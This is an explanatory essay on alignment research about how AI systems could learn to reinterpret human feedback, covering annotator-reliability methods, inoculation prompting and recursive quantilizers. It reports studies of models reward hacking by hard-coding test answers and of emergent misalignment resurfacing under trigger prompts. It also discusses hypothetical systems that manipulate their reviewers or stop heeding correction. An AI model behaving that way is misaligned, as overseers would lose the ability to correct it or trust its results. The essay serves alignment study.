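Language models learn much of this kind of interpretation from text, without anyone writing an RSA formula into them. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a game in which a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), for example, "early winter" was a clue for 70, and people guessed 76 on average. The largest models guessed about as accurately as people. Adding RSA reasoning didn't significantly improve the models' guesses, but it did improve their clues. The models' guesses varied less than people's, so a learner that relied on such a model could underestimate how many ways people might understand a remark.

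Training can help smaller models infer what a speaker means. In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write their own scenarios and explain what a speaker meant by comparing her words with what she could have said instead. The models then trained on these explanations. On PragMega, a test of implied meaning, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 73.4% to 80.5%. The same training without the comparison reached 77.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so this test alone doesn't establish that the comparison helped, but Park and colleagues found an advantage across four benchmarks.

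Models adapt less well to individual speakers. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had models build structures from coloured blocks, following instructions from two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 12 instructions that left out a colour or a number. The missing detail always matched the previous structure when Pia was speaking, but only 4 times out of 12 when Lisa was.

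A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and the model could ask one question per structure for a 5-point deduction. Asking and then building correctly therefore earned 5 points. Relying on the usual inference earned 10 points with Pia but lost 3.3 on average with Lisa, so the best strategy was to always question Lisa and never question Pia.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
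|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this strategy. In a separate test without questions, all three had given lower confidence ratings after Lisa's incomplete instructions than after Pia's. The gap was 0.6 points on a four-point scale for GPT-5.1 and 0.1 for Claude. The models were therefore somewhat sensitive to who was speaking, but this had little effect on whether they asked questions. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

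People may also want something other than to inform. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use a model in which a speaker chooses her words to increase

λ × the listener's reward + (1 − λ) × her own reward.

The speaker cares only about teaching at λ = 1 and only about her own gain at λ = 0. In simple scenarios, where the researchers stated who was recommending a product and what that person would earn from it, the judgments of language models without extended reasoning correlated with people's judgments at above 0.9. On 300 real sponsored adverts from YouTube, the correlation between language models' judgments and the λ model's predictions was below 0.2. Prompting the language models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives brought their judgments closer to the predictions. A learner that treats every rating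 as sincere teaching can similarly overlook the incentives of an annotator who rates answers highly to promote a product.

### Whether to build the communication model in

Wentworth suggested his idea to Demski in the comments on *Learning Normativity*, as another way to meet the demand for learning at every level. He would have a system use the communication prior when interpreting everything people give it, including its training data and source code. Programmers chose the code because they expected it to produce good behaviour, so the system could treat it as evidence of what they intended. If a programmer typed a plus sign where she needed a minus, the system might recognise the slip and do what she meant. Inverse reward design interprets a hand-written reward function in a similar way, but Wentworth would extend this to the whole program, including the part that models people.

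He hopes this approach will produce a basin of convergence, a range of starting designs close enough to what people intended for the system to correct the remaining errors itself. He suggests using toy models to find out which errors a system could recover from. He doesn't present this as a solution to alignment, because the system would still need a good enough model of people and some way of identifying what they value.

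Demski agreed that a system must recognise feedback as an attempt to communicate, and said that his own proposal lacked this entirely. But he objected to starting there, because the programmer would have to hard-code one theory of communication, which the system could never revise. Suppose the theory is that people always choose the most informative word. When a polite reviewer explains that she avoids harsh words, the system will interpret her explanation by the same theory. It may change its estimate of what she wanted, but it can't learn that the theory is wrong about her.

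Demski would rather first work out what it means for a system to learn at every level, which is the aim of his recursive quantilization proposal. People would then teach the system about communication as part of a broader education that includes how to avoid manipulating them. Shah, summarizing Demski's agenda, gave the example of a system that starts by taking statements literally and learns from feedback to consider why people chose them. Milli and Dragan's result gives some support for starting with literal readings, because they are the less harmful mistake while the system knows little about its teachers. However, Demski's system also needs some initial way of understanding what its teachers tell it.

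He granted that treating source code as a message might let Wentworth's system revise even its theory of communication, but thought this would be very difficult. Wentworth acknowledged another drawback. A system that can override everything has to start inside the basin, because it has no hard-coded assumptions to fall back on. If it starts out taking "no" as approval, it could also take "that isn't what I meant" as approval, and each attempt to correct it would then make it more confident in its mistake. A fixed rule to stop whenever someone says "no" would still work in that situation, but a system that can override everything would treat the rule as another message to interpret.

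## Learning which feedback to trust and rereading what was already given

If several people have judged the same things, a system can reinterpret old feedback without a theory of communication. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published such a method in 1979, for recovering patients' true responses from records that disagreed. It estimates the right answers and each person's reliability at the same time.

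### Estimating labels and reliability together

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that every item has one true label. It describes each annotator by a table of error rates, which gives the probability that she reports each label for a given true label. The learner knows neither the true labels nor the error rates at first, but it can use a guess at one to estimate the other. *DAiSEE* (2016) used the method to label videos of people for boredom and engagement. In its description, the learner estimates the most likely labels, uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to estimate the labels again, and repeats.

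*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the two formulas. In the first step,

P(true label is k | reports) ∝ π(k) × the product over annotators of θ(her report | k),

where π(k) is the share of items whose true label is k, and θ comes from each annotator's table. In the second step, the learner updates π and recalculates the tables:

θ(j | k) = (sum of P(true label is k) over the items she labelled j) / (the same sum over all her items).

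Suppose a reviewer who is right 90% of the time picks summary A, and two reviewers who are each right 60% of the time pick summary B. If A is better, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. With no earlier reason to favour either summary, the odds are 4:1 that A is better, even though B got more votes.

The learner isn't told that the careful reviewer is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, but it can work this out from how often the reviewers agree. Over many pairs, the careful reviewer agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. For a reviewer with accuracy p, define q as 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If two reviewers' mistakes are independent, they agree on a share (1 + q₁q₂)/2 of the pairs. Three reviewers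 give three such equations, which are solved by q = 0.8 for the careful reviewer and q = 0.2 for each of the others.

So do −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, which would mean that all three reviewers are wrong more often than right. Agreement between reviewers can't rule this out, for much the same reason that behaviour can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly wrong chooser. The learner avoids this solution by starting the loop from the majority vote, which in effect assumes that most people are usually right.

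That starting point also slows the learner down. In the first round, it estimates the careful reviewer's accuracy at 82% and the others' at 76%, because it compares each reviewer with a majority that includes their own vote. It still favours B in the disputed case by about 2:1. By about the sixth round it favours A, and with enough data the odds for A then approach 4:1. In general, the loop has weak guarantees. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of its solutions is hard to characterise, because the maximisation problem it solves isn't convex.

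With only two annotators, the learner has a single agreement rate, which can't show which annotator is more accurate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had this problem with two language models that classified code comments, so it used 400 human labels to set the initial estimates of the models' error rates.

Each time the learner changes its estimate of a reviewer's accuracy, it reweights every label she has given. It can also use the table to reverse what a label means. If a reviewer reports B for 80% of the pairs where A is better, and A for 80% of the pairs where B is better, perhaps because she has confused the buttons, her vote for B is 4:1 evidence for A.

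The same calculation works for words. Suppose one reviewer writes "weird" beside 40% of unusual summaries and 10% of bad ones, while a colleague writes it beside 10% of unusual summaries and 40% of bad ones. The word is then 4:1 evidence for "unusual" when the first reviewer writes it and 4:1 evidence for "bad" when the colleague does. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski asks for each piece of feedback to come with a "cloud of possible interpretations". His other example is that people who say they don't understand something often mean that they don't endorse it. A table of error rates is a simple version of such a cloud, limited to meanings that the programmer has listed.

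### Feedback that is worse before lunch

*SURF* (2020) points out that the standard method assumes a person's error rates are the same for every item. This assumption fails for Demski's reviewer, whose judgment gets worse just before lunch. The learner can handle this by keeping two tables for her, one for her labels just before lunch and one for the rest, as if they came from different people.

In the disputed case, suppose the careful reviewer voted for A just before lunch, when she is right only 60% of the time. Her vote is now worth 1.5:1. The other two votes are still worth 2:3 each, so the odds for A are 1.5 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 2:3, and B becomes the more likely answer. The learner makes this correction after it has already counted her vote at 9:1.

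Splitting the data leaves fewer labels in each table. A reviewer who got two of four labels wrong before lunch may only have been unlucky. The GitHub study makes its estimates more stable by adding a few imaginary labels to each table, most of them correct. A learner could similarly start the before-lunch table at the reviewer's usual accuracy.

An item's difficulty is another kind of context. An extension called GLAD sets the chance of a correct label to σ(ability × easiness). An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, 62% of the time at 0.25, and can only guess at 0. GLAD learns both ability and easiness from the labels, so it doesn't have to be told which items are hard. Learning how lunch affects accuracy, however, requires the time of each label.

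### When annotators share a bias

The method mainly assumes that, given the true label, annotators make mistakes independently of one another. If the two weaker reviewers in the example always made the same mistakes, their votes would count as one and the odds for A would be 6:1 instead of 4:1.

A shared bias can do much more damage, because the learner takes agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose two reviewers always pick the longer summary, which is better 60% of the time, while a third judges the content and is right 90% of the time. The first two agree on every pair, and each agrees with the third on 58% of pairs. The values of q that fit are 1, 1 and 0.16. The learner therefore estimates that the two biased reviewers are always right and the careful one is right 58% of the time, and more labels of the same kind make it more confident in these estimates.

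Adding an AI model to the panel may not help. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a version of the method that treats a classifier's predictions as the labels of one more annotator. If the classifier was trained on the same reviewers' labels, it has probably learned their preference for length, so its predictions will reinforce it. Labels from trusted experts would expose the bias, provided the experts don't share it, because the two biased reviewers would match only 60% of those labels.

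The method also treats sincere disagreement as error. If someone consistently wants something different from the majority, her table records many errors, and the learner discounts her votes or, if she disagrees often enough, counts them as evidence for the opposite answer. Hölder-DPO's search for mislabelled pairs has a similar weakness, and it judges each label separately, regardless of who gave it.

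### When the category itself goes

So far the learner has revised its estimate of how accurate a label is, but not its list of possible truths. Demski also wants feedback to remain usable when that list changes, as when a system stops distinguishing fruit from vegetables.

A learner can keep the information in the old labels by treating each one as a record of what somebody called a food, and then working out what that word implies about the categories it now uses. Suppose it now sorts foods by whether people eat them in savoury or sweet dishes, and recipes show how people eat some of the labelled foods. If people called 80% of those savoury foods and 10% of the sweet ones vegetables, then the label "vegetable" is 8:1 evidence that a food is savoury, even if that food appears in no recipe. In Dawid and Skene's terms, the table now relates old words to new categories, and the two lists don't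 have to match.

The individual labels for the tomato might show that gardeners called it a fruit and cooks called it a vegetable, which a single soft label would not show. The disagreement would then be informative about both botany and cooking. Demski makes the same point about grammar. A system may discover that the rules people taught it have exceptions and that the grammatical categories are less solid than people claimed, but a teacher's correction of "who" to "whom" would still be good evidence about formal writing.

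The Dawid–Skene method can estimate how old words relate to a new list of categories, but someone or something else has to supply the list.

### Why the original feedback has to be kept

All of these revisions start from the original labels. The Dawid–Skene method can reuse them because it keeps a table of who reported what and recalculates everything from it. A neural network doesn't store labels this way. Each label shifts many of the network's weights slightly, by an amount that depends on the model's prediction at the time, and later labels shift the same weights again. If a developer then learns that a reviewer's lunchtime labels deserve less trust, she can't find their contribution in the weights and reduce it.

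She can train a new model with corrected weights for each label if she still has the comparisons and their context, including who gave each label, when, under which instructions and with which options. Without the times, she knows that some labels are bad but not which ones.

Further training is a cheaper remedy, but it can leave traces of what the model learned earlier. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. This is known to cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. After they trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, the bad behaviour almost disappeared on ordinary questions. But when they asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the original training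 data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. That rate is still low, and the experiment didn't test reinterpreting labels, but it suggests that training on new data can counteract a learned behaviour without removing it.

### Changing what the same data teaches

Developers can influence what a network learns from feedback by changing the context provided during training. Two teams introduced the main method, inoculation prompting, in October 2025. Developers using it add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leave the answers unchanged, and remove the instruction when the model is deployed.

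In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and then tested the model without that instruction, it replied in English but still often used capitals.

A Bayesian learner would behave similarly. Suppose a model that isn't inclined to cheat has a 1% chance of writing code that works only on the visible test, and one that is inclined to cheat has a 90% chance. A training example containing such code is 90:1 evidence for the inclination to cheat. If the prompt asks for code that works only on the visible test, both models would write it, so the example is evidence for neither. Tan and colleagues suggest that, in real training, the instruction similarly makes the answer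 less surprising, which weakens the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the cheating case directly. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. All four of their inoculation instructions worked better than ordinary training followed by a request for honest code. With two of them, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, so it learned something about programming from examples of cheating.

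The method also limits emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut its rate from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

These experiments used fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a reward reinforces some of them, the results are mixed. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite an Anthropic study in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75–90% in production training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never once the researchers removed the inoculation instruction. But *Steering RL Training* found only partial protection. Its 4-billion-parameter model cheated 79% of the time without a countermeasure. With inoculation,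 some runs ended with little cheating and others with nearly the maximum possible, and the prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most. The Anthropic result doesn't contradict this, because that study measured how far cheating spread into other misconduct, not whether the model kept cheating.

Asking for bad behaviour during reinforcement learning can also lead the model to explore more of it. Recontextualization, a related method described in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), avoids this. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. If the model still gives a bad answer and earns a high reward for it, it learns the behaviour as something it had permission to do.

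### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation makes a behaviour depend on context, so the behaviour can return when the context does. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. When they trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models almost never did so without a system prompt. When the researchers put the prompt back, the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the behaviour in a substantial share of answers. The behaviour depended partly on the wording of the instruction, not only on its meaning.

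Some of the apparent benefit may not come from reinterpretation. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke found that models trained with an irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about Venus, sometimes showed less of what they had learned once the prompt was removed. A model trained with a fixed prompt can tie everything it learns from the data to that prompt, including habits that developers want to keep. When Riché and Warncke used thousands of wordings of the inoculation prompt, the wanted habits largely came back, but some of the unwanted ones also returned in most set-ups.

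A small set of clean examples helps with this. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) inoculated 95% of their data and trained on the remaining 5%, which contained only good behaviour, with a variety of ordinary prompts. They repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of training. The resulting models kept more of the good behaviour and showed less of the bad than models trained with standard inoculation. Putting bad examples in the clean set did serious harm, while inoculating good examples did little, so a developer who is unsure about an example should inoculate it.

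Africa and Holmes tried to make the context unreachable. They replaced the English instruction with a new token, a unit of text that the model learns to associate with the bad behaviour, and deleted the token before the model was used. In one test on advice about extreme sports, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method and 0.1% after this one. Africa and Holmes conclude that the behaviour is still in the model, but users can't type the input that triggers it. Attackers with access to the weights recovered much of the behaviour in two of the three models tested.

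The method failed on flattery, which is hard for inoculation in general because telling a model to discount a bad lesson doesn't teach it the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

It is also unclear how much the model's understanding of the instruction matters. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. But one prompt, which told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, became much less effective when they replaced the word "Behave" with "Respond". The original theory was that the instruction makes the rewarded behaviour count as obedience. In the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the work, a project member wrote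 that this theory was probably wrong. They now think that the prompt makes the model's behaviour worse than the behaviour in the training data, so training does not strengthen the model's tendency to cheat.

Under either explanation, a person does the reinterpreting. The developer has to know before training which behaviour the feedback wrongly rewards, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation. If she discovers the flaw after training, she needs the original data and another training run.

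*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) requires less foresight. It labels training examples by how someone evaluated them, so that a model can learn how weak and strong evaluation differ and then aim for the strong kind. Its two experiments are small, and people still choose the labels.

A system closer to Demski's aim would find the unreliable feedback in its own records, as the Dawid–Skene loop finds a careless reviewer, and then retrain under a corrected description of what that feedback meant. None of these experiments combines the two steps. A combined system would still judge its reviewers by a fixed rule, since the Dawid–Skene method always picks the error rates that make the recorded labels most probable and assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If the two reviewers who prefer long summaries explained their bias, the method could not use the explanation. Demski notes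 that learning what feedback means seems to leave training without a fixed loss function, and he considers this a serious challenge.

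## Letting a system revise its interpretation without ignoring people

Demski acknowledges in *Recursive Quantilizers II* that letting a system reinterpret feedback in any way seems to conflict with ensuring that it reliably listens to people, because it could choose an interpretation that lets it ignore anything they say.

Suppose a system is 99.9% sure that its summaries are the right length, and a reviewer keeps marking them as too long. If each mark counts as 4:1 evidence against that belief, five marks bring the system to about even odds. But if it has concluded that her feedback about length carries no information, a thousand marks will change nothing. If she writes, "You are wrong to ignore my comments about length," the system can discount that too, because it is also feedback about length.

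A system that had to take every mark literally would avoid this problem, but it would repeat the reviewer's errors. It would keep reading her "weird" as "bad" even after she had explained what she meant, and it would give full weight to the judgments she rushed before lunch.

### The missing loss function

Training normally needs a fixed loss function. If the system also learns what feedback means, it can reduce the loss in two ways. When a reviewer marks a padded summary as bad, the system can write shorter summaries, or it can conclude that she uses "bad" to mean "good". Either change makes its output agree with her feedback. To choose between them, the system needs another loss function that scores interpretations.

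The Dawid–Skene method scores interpretations by a fixed rule, which fails when most reviewers share a bias. Learning a better rule would take a third loss function, which could also be wrong.

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski describes what goes wrong at each of the first few levels. A hand-written value function fails because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it. A system that learns values may manipulate the people who teach it, and even if it can't, their behaviour alone doesn't reveal what they value. Armstrong suggests giving the learner the right prior information, but then someone has to specify how it should acquire that information.

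Demski's answer is to use one learner for every level, and some lessons plausibly carry over from one level to the next. Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, is useful at nearly every level, and so is knowing what manipulation looks like. In *Normativity*, Demski (2020) describes the aim as an updating process that can revise any of its beliefs, including those about what makes an updating process legitimate.

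Jérémy found none of this satisfying as a solution. He argued that learning a mapping from feedback to meaning only restates the problem, because the feedback that teaches the mapping is no more trustworthy than the rest. A learner that judges itself stops the regress, but its conclusions depend heavily on its prior, and nothing guarantees that two such learners would agree. He still thought the agenda was useful as a set of open problems.

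### Feedback on how a system reasons

Feedback on answers can't correct every fault. A system might choose a good summary because it predicted that the reviewer was too tired to object. The fault is in the system's reasoning, so correcting it requires process-level feedback.

The comments on *Learning Normativity* explain why a learner might settle on a bad theory of its teachers. The hypothesis that people value whatever their feedback indicates, even feedback that the system obtained by manipulating them, predicts the feedback very accurately, so evidence from answers favours it. With process-level feedback, which is feedback on how the system reasons, people could reject the hypothesis directly.

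A Bayesian learner can accept such a rejection but learns very little from it. Suppose it gives one honest hypothesis a probability of 60% and four manipulative ones 10% each. After people inspect and reject one of the manipulative hypotheses, the remaining probabilities must add up to 100%, so the honest hypothesis rises to 67%, but the other three manipulative ones also rise, to 11% each. People would have to find and reject every bad hypothesis separately. Demski wants one rejection to count against every hypothesis with the same fault.

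An obvious remedy is an overseer, a separate part of the system that learns from people's judgments which hypotheses are bad. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski objects that people could then give no such feedback about the overseer, which is just as likely to contain bad hypotheses. A reader suggested a component that logs and judges the system's thoughts, changes the system accordingly and occasionally changes itself. Demski agreed that this problem alone might not take years to solve, but pointed out that once hypotheses can judge one another, the system's trust in a hypothesis may depend on its existing trust in that same hypothesis. Each new observation would then set off further rounds of changes, and it is unclear how the system should calculate them.

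People also have to understand what they are judging. Demski grants that nobody could give good process-level feedback without powerful tools for inspecting a system's reasoning. He is trying to determine what kind of system people would want to build if they had those tools.

### Quantilizers

Demski builds his proposals from quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group. Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market without accounting for whether this causes a crash. If the system searches for the most profitable plan, it may well find one that causes a crash.

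A quantilizer draws its options from a safe distribution, a source of options that are often mediocre but very rarely catastrophic, such as the plans that human traders would make. It ranks them with a value function and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If a share c of the options in the safe distribution is catastrophic, the risk is at most

c/q.

In the worst case, every catastrophic option ranks in the top fraction q, and the quantilizer picks each option there 1/q times as often as the safe distribution would. If one option in a million is catastrophic and q is 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000.

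*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when this kind of guarantee holds. It treats the true value of an action as its explicit score plus an unstated part, and assumes that, on average, people's demonstrations do well enough on the unstated part. If the score mostly overestimates how good actions are, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. But if the score can also underestimate them without limit, there is no guarantee. The demonstrations may then do well on average only because some excellent actions make up for harmful ones, and a quantilizer could discard the excellent actions and keep the harmful ones.

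Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that optimised it fell over. Quantilizers got better true results than the optimising agents in all three games, but they didn't reliably beat simply imitating people. A quantilizer with q at 1% did much better than imitation at hopping, while quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

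### The first recursive version

A quantilizer needs a value function, a safe distribution and a value of q, and people could get any of these wrong. In the version he set out in *Learning Normativity*, Demski has the system learn all three by quantilizing. It works with bundles, each containing an answer for the user, a value function, a safe distribution and a value of q. One round has three steps:

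1. The system draws three bundles at random.
2. It takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and q from the last.
3. It quantilizes with these. The options it ranks are also bundles, so the result is a new bundle.

Repeating this builds a tree in which earlier bundles select later ones. Demski looks for a stationary distribution, a mix of bundles that another round would leave unchanged. A system that reaches this distribution has learned at every level, in the sense that adding more levels makes no difference.

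Many mixes are stationary, including useless and harmful ones, and the starting mix determines which one the system reaches. The system therefore assigns a probability to each possible starting mix. When people reject a bundle, the system lowers the probability of every starting mix that leads to it. People can give feedback at any level, because they can reject a bundle for its wrong answer, for its bad value function, or because its value function would approve of other bundles that contain suspicious code.

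Demski judged that this version failed on reinterpretation. Someone has to decide in advance how each piece of feedback changes the probabilities, and the change is permanent. If the reviewer's lunchtime labels count against certain bundles and the system later learns that her judgment is poor before lunch, those bundles don't regain their lost probability. The bundles may get better at interpreting other data, but the feedback that selects among them keeps its original meaning.

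Demski also found a gap in process-level feedback. Harmful bundles in the starting mix could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle flaws, then disappear from later rounds, so people inspecting the final mix would not find them. People could reject harmful bundles in the starting mix directly, but nothing in the system selected that mix, so the rejection wouldn't teach the system which kinds of selection to avoid. The only remedy Demski saw was to require the starting mix to be stationary already, and he didn't know how to find such a mix without running bundles that might be harmful.

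### The second version

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the system selects among question-answering systems. Anyone can ask one of these for an answer to an ordinary question, but also for a way to score other systems or a safe distribution of them. The ideal process runs as follows:

1. People supply a safe distribution of question-answering systems and a loss function that scores them.
2. The process quantilizes, which gives a new distribution of better systems.
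3. It draws two systems independently, asks one for a loss function and the other for a safe distribution, and quantilizes again with these.
4. It repeats the third step until another round makes no difference.

The initial loss function can be crude. It might turn people's explicit ratings into a score and ignore their written comments and the context. Later systems supply loss functions that can use the whole record, including comments and context. Demski sees no need to build language understanding into the initial loss function, since explicit feedback should train the systems to understand language anyway.

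Systems also learn how to judge one another from the record, which contains many human answers to questions, as well as examples of people marking what is wrong in a system's code or individual reasoning steps. Each system's judges are other systems from separate branches of the process, so they can notice its mistakes independently.

The lunchtime labels show how later rounds could reinterpret feedback. Suppose the record contains 100 of the reviewer's labels, five of which she got wrong just before lunch. A literal system that reproduces all her labels scores 100, and a careful system that discounts the lunchtime labels scores 95. A maximiser would choose the literal system, but a quantilizer can choose either, provided both rank in the top fraction. If a careful system supplies the loss function for the next round, careful systems will score higher than literal ones, and the five wrong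 labels will lose their influence.

People still control where the process starts. If they see a system dismissing complaints about its own behaviour, they can mark this as bad, and the first round will take that feedback literally. They can also mark down systems that overlook this fault when judging others, and systems that fail to notice when a judge has overlooked it. Demski concludes that the final result depends completely on a literal reading of people's feedback and is also completely the product of a more careful reading.

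Taking feedback literally in the first round can also do damage. If people mark every departure from their labels as a refusal to listen, that round may eliminate the careful systems, leaving none for later rounds. The design therefore relies on people's explicit feedback being good enough to preserve at least some systems that would interpret it better.

Demski based this version on iterated amplification, a method from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's method, a person answers questions with the help of AI systems trained on earlier answers. The person makes the final decisions at every stage, which may be safer but could limit what the system can do. In Demski's version, people can point out flaws in human reasoning, and the system tries to reason better than they do.

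### When feedback arrives late

Running the ideal process would take unlimited computing power. Demski's practical version trains a model to approximate the distribution that each round produces, then draws the next round's systems from that model. If the approximations were perfect, it would reach the same result. But this version assumes all the feedback is available at the start, whereas people would want to watch the system and correct it as it develops.

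Demski thinks this is where his implementation puts robust listening at serious risk. After a few rounds, the systems themselves interpret new feedback. He warns that a partly developed system can easily stop listening on important matters where it is sure people are mistaken. In the earlier example, the reviewer's thousandth complaint about length would then have no effect, because it would never pass through a literal first round.

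The outcome depends heavily on how much feedback people have given. With very little, Demski expects later rounds to produce nonsense. With a moderate amount, the process might go well or might produce capable but harmful systems. With enough, he hopes the process would reach a range of starting points from which every further round improves alignment. Developers should therefore run few rounds until they have gathered plenty of feedback, but nobody knows in advance how many rounds a system can go through and still respond properly to new feedback.

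Shah saw a dilemma for any system that learns at all levels. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad way of interpreting all later feedback. If it doesn't, the system can't use early feedback to interpret later feedback better.

Demski replied that a system could avoid both problems by starting from scratch whenever people add feedback. The system pools all the feedback and first interprets it literally, using the initial loss function, then reinterprets the whole pool with a slightly better understanding each round. No piece of feedback has priority because it came first, and the system eventually applies its most sophisticated interpretation to all of it. Every restart also repeats the literal interpretation, so the system can't skip a correction because it has become overconfident.

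Demski offered this as proof that the dilemma is avoidable in principle, but admitted that restarting so often would be impractical. He suggested training the system to aim for the result it would have reached with all its current feedback from the start. Shah was not persuaded that this would stop early feedback from locking in a bad interpretation, and they left the point unresolved. Restarting removes the effect of the order in which feedback arrives, but the first round will still fail if the pool of feedback contains too many mistakes.

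### How the risk grows

Quantilizing gives a weaker bound on risk the more strongly it selects, and the recursive process selects again in every round. Suppose c is one in a million and each round's output serves as the safe distribution for the next. Each round then divides the bound by q, and the table shows the bound after different numbers of rounds.

| Rounds | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
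| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0004% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0008% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0.006% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With q at 1%, the guarantee is worthless after three rounds, and gentler selection only delays this. The bound assumes that each round favours every catastrophic system it can, so the real risk may be far lower, but the bound was the reason for using quantilizers.

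Demski hoped for a better bound that accounts for improvement between rounds. If the system gets better at recognising catastrophes each round, it can avoid dangers that it could only hedge against in the previous round. For example, if the first round carries a risk of one in 10,000 and the risk halves each round after that, the total risk stays below one in 5,000 however many rounds there are. He did not know how to show that the risk would fall that fast.

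He also worried about drift. The process draws its judges at random, and a bad judge can select a bad system, which may then judge others. In the earlier example, if careful and literal judges always select their own kind, and 30% of systems are careful after one round, that share never changes. If literal judges instead choose a careful system one time in ten, the careful share rises to 76% after ten more rounds. If only careful judges make exceptions, choosing a literal system one time in ten, it falls to about 10%. Repetition strengthens whichever tendency is already there, so the starting systems must tend to select good ones.

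Demski also argues that good systems are rare. Many sets of values are internally consistent, and systems built on most of them would be just as stable as one built on human values. Suppose one system in a thousand in the safe distribution has roughly the right values, and ten in a thousand have coherent values that would be catastrophic. The quantilizer needs a q of about 0.1% to pick out the right one, but c is 1%, so c/q is 10 and the bound guarantees nothing. Most of the work would therefore be in building a safe distribution that already excludes nearly all the bad systems.

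In the comments below the proposal, Demski suggested several repairs. The process could sample small variations on the current system, so that people wouldn't have to find a good one among arbitrary programs. It would then be enough for catastrophic changes to be rare among systems close to a good one. This needs a measure of closeness that compares more than answers, because a system could give almost the same answers as before but recommend a successor with reversed values. The measure would also have to compare successors, and successors of successors, and each addition makes sampling harder.

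Demski would also let the process continue only when a new system is better than all earlier ones, perhaps on several qualities at once, including the safety of its reasoning and its chance of causing a catastrophe. Such requirements weaken the original bound on risk. If each of four unrelated qualities improves in half of the candidates, only one candidate in 16 improves on all four. Selecting from that sixteenth multiplies the bound by 16 each round, so a bound that starts at one in a million reaches 100% after five rounds. The repair therefore works only if the estimates of risk are accurate enough to replace the bound. Those estimates come from the earlier systems, and he notes that one bad estimate in the chain could itself be a catastrophe.

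By the end he suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. Each round builds a new account of good reasoning from the previous round's principles, and he saw no guarantee that these accounts would be consistent with one another. A quantilizer also selects one system at a time, so it is a poor model of a group of experts who each understand a different subject.

### Shah's objections

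Shah doubted that people can give good feedback at high levels, because when they think about how to judge ways of judging, they often overlook considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski agreed that this is a significant barrier, but he wants a system that can handle feedback at any level without requiring it at every level.

He argues that feedback at one level generalises to others because a question-answering system has to be compact, so the same parts of it will serve several levels. Suppose people correct a judgment about how to learn values. Systems that got this wrong probably made related mistakes at other levels, so selecting against those systems removes those mistakes too. The correction is also an example of how to evaluate such judgments, which is a skill one level up.

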